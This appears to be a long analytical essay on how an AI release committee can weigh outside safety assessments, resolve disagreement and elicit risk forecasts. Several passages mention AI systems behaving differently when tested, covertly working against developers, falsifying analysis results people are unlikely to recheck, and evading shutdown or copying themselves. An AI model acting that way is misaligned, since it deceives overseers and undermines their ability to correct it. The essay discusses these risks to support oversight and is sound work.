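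Anthropic has adopted part of this idea by promising to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But the experts who assess the risks also draft the Risk Report. A separate author who had access to the same files, and whose career didn't depend on the launch, would have more reason to keep looking for evidence of risk.

Using advocates has drawbacks too. Each has a reason to hide whatever helps the other side, and the work takes more people and time. Also, if one advocate argues for a 0.1% chance of severe harm and the other for 20%, the figures show how far each could stretch the evidence, and the midpoint isn't anyone's honest estimate.

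### What outside assessors are allowed to see

Outside testers work for a different employer than the people who wrote the report, but they have often had very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects examples from company and testers' reports. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The testing group SecureBio had eight days with versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

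Anthropic has since given outsiders much better access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data.

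Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Anthropic must obtain one if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company looks for people whose reputations give them a reason to be candid. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its power to request a review of the August report.

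The timing of Anthropic's outside reviews makes them less useful for a release decision. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. Executives approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and trust look at the report. Until then, a reviewer may find a serious flaw after the company has already acted on the forecast.

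OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms and concludes that they fall well short of the pledge, though he welcomes the work and the choice of assessors.

| Assessor | Main task | Limits |
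|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
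| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, is the most relevant to release committees because it would cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding on a release. But thezvi objects that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over the process, including its right in many cases to approve individual researchers. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it was unfavourable, but can limit how much of the supporting evidence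 Apollo publishes.

Some of Apollo's terms do make silence more informative. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may announce the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. A reader then knows that something is missing, which the committee in Dye's model doesn't know. But the reader still can't tell whether OpenAI refused because the information was damaging or because it was secret. Apollo also can't report what it might have heard from employees it never met.

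### Reviewers who disagreed with Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, which show how an outside reviewer can accept a forecast while rejecting the argument for it. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor bad behaviour that the tests had missed.

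The May review, which covered the staff survey, was harsher. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic had also reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. A release committee has to decide before the public has used the model.

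Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review. That power would normally make it hard to draw conclusions from a published review, because readers wouldn't know how many unfavourable ones the company had blocked. But METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been easy to notice. Anthropic could also have vetoed a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

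In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company described AI's speed-up of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A committee member who had only the public version could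 reasonably have concluded that the company was quite sure the speed-up was some way below two.

Readers can't fully check METR's own conclusions either. Its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker one to keep them from a release committee whose members are bound to secrecy.

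### Who compiles the evidence at OpenAI

Until the summer of 2026, a single OpenAI group, the Preparedness team, assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, but the company denies this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the Preparedness team, now works on AI systems that improve themselves.

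The Next Web gives reasons for and against the change. A specialist who works beside the engineers may notice problems that a central team would miss, and a central team's warnings can go unread. But no single team now sees all the risks together, and people on a product team may find it harder to call for a halt. The reporting line to Jain should make calling for a halt easier, if it works as the spokesperson described.

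Forecasts are harder for a committee to compare when they come from separate specialists instead of one team. One team can apply the same standard to biological and cyber risks, but two specialists may not. If both put the chance of severe harm at 1%, one may have included a wide margin for error while the other gave a best guess, and the committee won't know unless it asks. The committee also needs someone to forecast harms that involve several subjects, such as an attack on a laboratory's computers to obtain biological data.

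### Making the premises visible

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a model is safe enough to release, and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so that readers can question them one by one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it for AI developers, arguing that they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

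METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of AI researchers, but it was uncertain whether this was enough to show that the risk was low. AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction, and Anthropic hadn't shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Readers would not have learned of either gap if METR had given only an overall verdict of "low risk".

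Members can also check their forecasts by dividing the argument into its premises. If a safety claim depends on four premises that must all hold, and a member gives each an independent 90% chance, the argument has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of being sound. The claim could still be true for some other reason, but a member who was 95% confident because of this argument would need to find that reason or lower their forecast.

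A developer still writes its own safety case and can leave out a premise that nobody thinks to question. Apollo's work at OpenAI will address part of this problem by testing particular claims, such as the claim that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards. Its findings could change a committee member's confidence in one premise without requiring a new review of the whole argument.

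### Evidence prepared by AI systems

Developers and assessors increasingly use AI to analyse evidence about AI. METR staff and another outside researcher who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

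A committee can estimate ordinary errors like these by having people recheck a random sample. Anthropic also raises the possibility of deliberate deception, warning in its policy that once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be good at manipulating evidence. It therefore recommends that anyone assessing threats from AI consider carefully whether much of the key evidence is suspect. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a commitment by Anthropic.

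Random checks are less reliable against deception, because a system that could recognise which results people were likely to recheck could falsify the others. Agreement between two AI analysts may not help much either if they are copies of the same model, because they could share a fault. A committee member who learns that AI did most of the analysis should therefore ask which conclusions people have reproduced from the raw records, and give a wider range for any forecast that depends on conclusions nobody has reproduced.

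## Finding out what the members disagree about

Suppose that two members of the committee have read all the evidence and are still far apart. An economist puts the chance of severe harm within a year of full release at 1%, and a security engineer puts it at 20%. Before they argue about the totals, the chair can ask each of them to split the forecast into steps. If the harm they fear is a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, their figures (invented here) might look like this:

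| Step | Economist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to misuse the model | 50% | 50% |
| It gets past the safeguards, if it tries | 20% | 80% |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion, if it gets past them | 10% | 50% |
| All three happen | 1% | 20% |

The two members agree about how many criminals are interested, so the committee can stop discussing that. They differ by a factor of four on the safeguards and a factor of five on the damage, which multiply to give the factor of 20 between their forecasts.

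### Why two members give different figures

The economist and the engineer may have different outcomes in mind. She may count as damage what thousands of companies would spend on emergency repairs, while he counts only what the attackers steal or destroy. A written definition would fix this, and the chair can test it by asking both members to apply it to a few borderline cases. Isch, Tetlock and Clark observe in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because researchers use the same words for different things and never clarify what they disagree about.

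The members may also have seen different evidence. If the engineer has read the full logs of an outside tester's attacks on the safeguards and the economist has read only a summary, the economist should read the logs too. If the logs are confidential, the engineer can at least tell him how much more likely such results would be if the safeguards were weak than if they were strong.

Two people who have read the same logs can still use different causal models or comparison cases. The economist may compare the new model with the company's last ten, none of which caused severe harm. The engineer may think of the hacking tools that leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017, which attackers used in a worldwide attack about a month later. They won't settle which comparison is better by reading more, so they need to find something observable that they would predict differently, such as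 how quickly hospitals and small companies install an urgent security update.

Finally, members may weigh the harm differently. The chair can check by asking each member how likely severe harm would have to be before they preferred withholding the model to a full release. For the five members in the earlier example, who valued full release at 1 − 40p, the answer is 2.5%. A member who set the loss at 400 instead of 40 would say 0.25%. Better evidence wouldn't settle this difference, so the members would have to negotiate or leave the weighting to whoever has the authority to set it.

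### Which kinds of disagreement are common

People who argue publicly about AI risk seem to disagree mostly about causes and forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests said about AI on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models sorted each guest's premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

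On existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements (those that did not follow from another disagreement) but only 29% of the premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots and 11% of the premises. Current facts made up a smaller share of the roots (19%) than of the premises (39%), as did value judgements (11% and 17%). For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and Yampolskiy doesn't.

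Guests often left their values unspoken, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted. The result may also apply poorly to a release committee. No podcast guest favoured extinction, so the guests were unlikely to disagree about values on that topic. A committee has to decide how much useful software to give up for a small reduction in risk, and reasonable people differ about that. On AI companions, where the good and bad outcomes are less obvious, values and definitions appeared more often among the disagreements than among the premises, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

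*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years.

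On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Their average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, falling to about 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10% even with those precautions.

Saeri and colleagues distinguish between the kinds of disagreement that remained. The experts' disagreement over who is vulnerable to a risk was largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. They also disagreed about who is responsible, which is largely a normative question. More data would not settle whether a company that only supplies computing power should answer for harm caused by other people's AI systems. On severity, the experts' central estimates were close together, but they disagreed sharply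 about the chance of a catastrophe. The five members of the hypothetical committee also disagree about that chance.

Some of the divergence on severity may come from definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. They warn that experts may have focused on one of these and neglected the others. They also described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but different people took part in those, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

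A release committee shouldn't use the 21.5% as a starting point for its own forecast. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and some had put themselves forward. They rated only the risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

### When honest people should end up agreeing

It is surprisingly hard to explain why two people who trust each other would still disagree after exchanging forecasts. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, their forecasts must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other. They must have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would hold before seeing any evidence, and both must update it correctly. Their current forecasts must also be common knowledge,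 which means that each person knows both forecasts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Suppose two members both start at 50% on whether a model can carry out a certain attack. Each privately runs an independent test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. One gets a positive result and moves to 80%, while the other gets a negative result and moves to 20%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both members go back to 50%. If both tests had been positive, each would have announced 80%, and both would have moved to 94%, because two positive results are stronger evidence than one.

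When members know each other's forecasts and still differ, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false. They may have started from different priors, one of them may have reasoned badly, or they may doubt each other's honesty or competence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard to establish what each person honestly believes. Both problems are likely on a release committee, where a security engineer and an economist have had different careers and each may suspect the other of adjusting a forecast to influence the vote.

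The chair can still use the theorem as a checklist. If the engineer and the economist have pooled their evidence and trust each other's honesty, any remaining disagreement comes from their priors or from a mistake in someone's reasoning, and the chair can ask about both. The theorem doesn't cover differences in values, and the committee can't use it to determine which member is right.

### Whether to move towards a colleague

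Philosophers have argued about what you should do when a peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the matter as you are, disagrees with you. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Both are usually reliable, and neither shows any sign of having made a mistake this time. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, because the mistake is as likely to be hers as her friend's.

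In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues for giving a peer's view as much weight as your own. Suppose you could favour your own answer in every disagreement simply because it was yours. Elga considers it absurd that, after many disagreements, you could then count the cases in which you took yourself to be right and conclude, without checking any answers, that you were the better judge.

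Thomas Kelly defended standing firm in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). In his view, what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the economist has read the test results correctly and the engineer has misread them, he has a good reason for his 1% and she has no good reason for her 20%. It would be odd if her mistake obliged him to move halfway towards her estimate. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly softened this position by accepting that a peer's opinion is itself some evidence. He thinks you should weigh it alongside the original evidence.

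Kelly's view is hard to apply in practice because someone who has misread the evidence feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly. When two qualified members disagree about something narrow, such as how to read a table of test results, it is therefore safer for each to move towards the other's view. Both should lower their confidence and check the table again.

Broader disputes are harder, because the members may not regard each other as peers. Elga accepts that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each side has reason to doubt the other's judgement in general. The engineer and the economist may likewise disagree about how fast technology changes, how competent criminals are and how well governments respond. Neither has a record of forecasting AI disasters that could show who does it better.

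A member who keeps their forecast in such a dispute should at least be able to identify the step where they think a colleague went wrong. Members who change their forecast should leave their original figure on the record. Otherwise, a reader could mistake five similar final forecasts for independent judgements when four of the members had simply deferred to the fifth.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

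In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were experts in the field.

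The institute had reason to expect a hard task. In an earlier tournament it ran, specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. This may have been because the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the new project was smaller and more intensive. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

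Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly a response to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were starting to respond, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses as the reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected powerful AI, with a median forecast of around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts of the chance that AI would have some severely bad effect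 on humanity over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

The two groups based these forecasts on different comparison cases and standards of evidence. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

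This was one study of 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, and its main question won't have an answer until 2100. A release committee that forecasts one year ahead may find it easier to make progress, but it shouldn't count on discussion to bring forecasts of 1% and 20% closer together. Isch and colleagues heard from 29 scholars involved in 13 adversarial collaborations in other subjects. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though they often came to understand the problem better. Even these results may overstate how well such collaborations work, because nobody who had dropped out of one responded.

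### Finding questions that could change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast or recommendation. An obvious crux for the engineer and the economist is whether skilled outsiders can get past the safeguards. Suppose, for simplicity, that a two-week test would settle this completely. If the outsiders failed, both members' forecasts would drop to about zero. If they succeeded, the economist's would rise to 5% (50% × 10%) and the engineer's to 25% (50% × 50%).

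The gap between the engineer and the economist is now 19 percentage points. After the test, it would be 20 points if the outsiders succeed and zero if they fail. The engineer gives the outsiders an 80% chance of success and therefore expects an average gap of 16 points. The economist gives them a 20% chance and expects an average gap of 4. Both therefore expect the test to narrow the gap. If the outsiders succeed, the members will know that their remaining disagreement is entirely about the damage.

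The test helps because the two members predict different results. If both had given the outsiders an 80% chance, the economist's forecast would have been 4% and the gap 16 points. The average gap after the test would also have been 16 points (0.8 × 20), so they could not have expected the test to bring them closer. A chair who wants to narrow a disagreement should therefore look for questions whose answers the members predict differently.

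The participants in the 2023 study found few good cruxes, or questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, because they wanted real demonstrations more than theory, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. For the median pair of opponents, one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, were worse cruxes.

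The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about progress in aligning AI with what people want, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about evidence of AI systems seeking power. A committee that ordered only the tests its most worried member asked for could therefore spend weeks on them without changing anyone else's forecast.

A question about a dramatic event can be uninformative if the event is unlikely. The safeguards test has an 80% chance of raising the engineer's forecast by 5 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 20 points, so the average movement is 8 points. Suppose her forecast would also jump to 90% if a rival's similar model caused a disaster next month, but she gives that only a 1% chance. Her forecast would then almost certainly stay close to where it was, and the average movement would be about 1.4 points.

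*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for choosing questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this figure considerably, and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. From there they moved on to a later event, building a tree that ended with the final outcome. The researchers rewrote the events as 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

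The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among those with answers due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, but the popular questions set a very low standard. The best popular question would resolve 0.28% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, on average, and the best question from the interviews would resolve 6.34%. That question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an ineffectual response, which a committee would want to prevent rather than wait to observe. The exact ratio is also unreliable because only eight people rated the questions.

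The full method takes too much work for most release decisions, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that draw one or two questions from each participant. A committee could ask every member for one event, observable within the next few weeks, that would at least double or halve their forecast. Each member would also state how likely the event is and what their forecast would be if it does or doesn't happen. The chair can check these answers, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the member's present forecast, as the engineer's do, since 80% of 25% is 20%.

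### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Members of a committee that votes unanimously may still disagree about how likely severe harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose that two members each value withholding at zero and release at 1 − pL, where p is the member's estimate of the chance of severe harm and L is the weight the member gives to it. The first thinks harm is unlikely but would be terrible, with p = 0.5% and L = 100. The second thinks harm is quite likely but tolerable, with p = 20% and L = 3. Both favour release, which is worth 0.5 to the first member and 0.4 to the second.

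Now suppose that the chair averages their beliefs and their weights separately. The average p is 10.25% and the average L is 51.5, so release is worth 1 − 0.1025 × 51.5, or about −4.3. The committee's average view is strongly against an option that every member supports. The reason becomes clear when each belief is combined with each weight:

| | L = 100 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.985 |
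| p = 20% | −19 | 0.4 |

The average of the four values, −4.3, is negative because of the −19. The −19 combines the tolerant member's belief about how likely harm is with the cautious member's view of how bad it would be, so release is a terrible idea if each of them is right about what worries them most.

People can agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he argues against the usual rule that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He thinks the rule is convincing when members also agree on the reasons, but not when their reasons conflict.

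Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler had already proposed a narrower rule in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). They describe two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them must be too confident, so their agreement to fight is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea. Under the narrower rule, unanimous preferences bind the group only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that the choice depends on. They proved that a group that follows this rule and maximises expected value must use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted average of their values. The rule would not oblige the committee to release the model, because its members disagree about p.

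There are arguments for letting the agreement count. It seems strange to overrule both members with a figure, −4.3, that neither accepts. The figure also depends on the choice of average, since geometric means of p and L would give about +0.45. Gilboa and Schmeidler later proposed a less demanding test with Larry Samuelson in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). An agreement passes if there is some single set of probabilities under which everyone would still agree. The duellists fail because no single chance of victory could make both of them want to fight. The two committee members pass because both would favour release if p were below 1%.

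However, passing this test does little to reassure the public when one member believes that p is 20%. The argument from consent is also weaker for a release committee than for two people making a private bargain, because most of the people who would be harmed have no vote. The chair should therefore ask for p and L separately even when everyone recommends release. If new evidence raised the cautious member's estimate from 0.5% to just 2%, release would be worth −1 to that member, who would no longer recommend it.

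## Collecting forecasts from people without a track record

None of the committee's five members has a record of forecasting AI disasters, so the chair can't tell whose estimate of p, the chance of severe harm, deserves the most weight. The chair can still avoid some errors by collecting the estimates through a structured procedure, which researchers call an elicitation. Engineers have used elicitations to estimate the risks of nuclear plants, and climate scientists have used them to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

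### Asking the question

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang would be to create working malware with help from an AI model of a given ability. The experts wanted to know how well the victim was defended, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve a sample task every time or only once. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

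A release committee could start by asking forecasters how likely it is that attackers will use the model to cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year of full release. It would still need a rule for deciding whether attackers had used this model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that public trackers of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. The committee should therefore decide in advance who will judge the outcome and what evidence that person will accept.

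Members should answer in numbers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed to the phrase, but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. Vague forecasts are also hard to prove wrong, so a forecast of a "significant" rise in damage is much easier to defend afterwards than a forecast of a tenfold rise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that if someone forecasts a tenfold rise and nothing changes, everyone can see that the forecast needs a review.

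Each committee member privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before anyone speaks. Otherwise, if a security engineer opened the meeting with 20%, a colleague who had been thinking of 0.5% might say 3% without realizing that the first number had influenced them.

The estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the member's confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* recommends asking for a range to reduce overconfidence. It also reports that more confident people are no more accurate on average, so the chair shouldn't give a member extra weight for sounding sure.

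A range around a probability shows how far the member thinks the estimate could move if they knew more. Two members may both put the probability of severe harm at 5%, one with a range of 4% to 6% and the other with a range of 0.5% to 20%. Further tests are more likely to change the second member's mind.

The chair can compare ranges only if they express the same confidence. Suppose a member gives a low of 2%, a best estimate of 5% and a high of 10%, and is 50% confident in that range. To turn it into an 80% range, the chair can multiply each distance from the best estimate by 80/50, or 1.6. The low becomes 5 − 3 × 1.6 = 0.2%, and the high becomes 5 + 5 × 1.6 = 13%. This rule is crude. If the member's low had been 1%, it would have become −1.4%, which the chair would have to round up to zero.

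Next, the chair circulates all the figures and reasons without names. The members discuss them, mainly to find misunderstandings and share evidence. Each member then gives a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with anyone else's.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

These steps follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues used it with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. IDEA is a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) starts similarly but ends with the group agreeing on an answer.

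| Method | How members exchange views | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A facilitator circulates anonymous summaries over several rounds | Usually the average or median of the last round |
| IDEA | Members talk openly between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates |
| SHELF | Members talk openly after private estimates | One probability distribution that the group agrees on |

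Under SHELF, members try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. This works well when their estimates are fairly close, but a group whose estimates run from 0.1% to 20% would have to settle on a figure that few of them believe. Delphi protects members from a domineering colleague, but *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. IDEA probably suits a release committee best because it is quicker and keeps every member's final estimate separate.

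There is reasonable evidence that people become more accurate after seeing one another's answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews the experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people who had not interacted; they were less accurate in two and tied in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about experts forecasting something new. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could reproduce. People who helped develop the protocol wrote the paper.

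The malware study shows that discussion can correct some errors but not others. The researchers told the experts to assume that the gang had a 25% chance of success without AI, then asked for its chance with an AI model that could solve nothing harder than a given task. For the easiest task, six of the seven experts whose answers counted first gave estimates between 25% and 35%, and the seventh said 75%. After the discussion, all seven estimates were between 25.5% and 30%.

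Only five of the experts were still taking part for the hardest task. Three finished at 70%, 70% and 75%, and the other two at 38%. The organisers had split the experts into two groups at the start, and the three higher forecasts all came from one group and the two lower ones from the other. One group had concluded that many gangs lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other had concluded that neat test problems are a poor guide to real attacks, which are much messier.

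Five people are too few to show how much of this came from the discussions and how much from who happened to be in each group. But the members of each group would have thought they were close to agreement. A committee that always meets as one group can't find out whether it would have settled on a different estimate. It could check by splitting into two halves to discuss the question, then comparing their second estimates before everyone meets.

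### Fifty estimates about ransomware

In a larger exercise, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. They invited 43 experts to an IDEA exercise, and nine accepted. These experts worked on only one of the models, in which a gang attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays. The model had ten parts, such as the number of gangs and the chance of breaking in, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each part, so each expert made 50 sets of estimates per round.

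The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks or the damage from each, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. A release committee will therefore probably disagree most about quantities, especially when it reviews the most capable new models.

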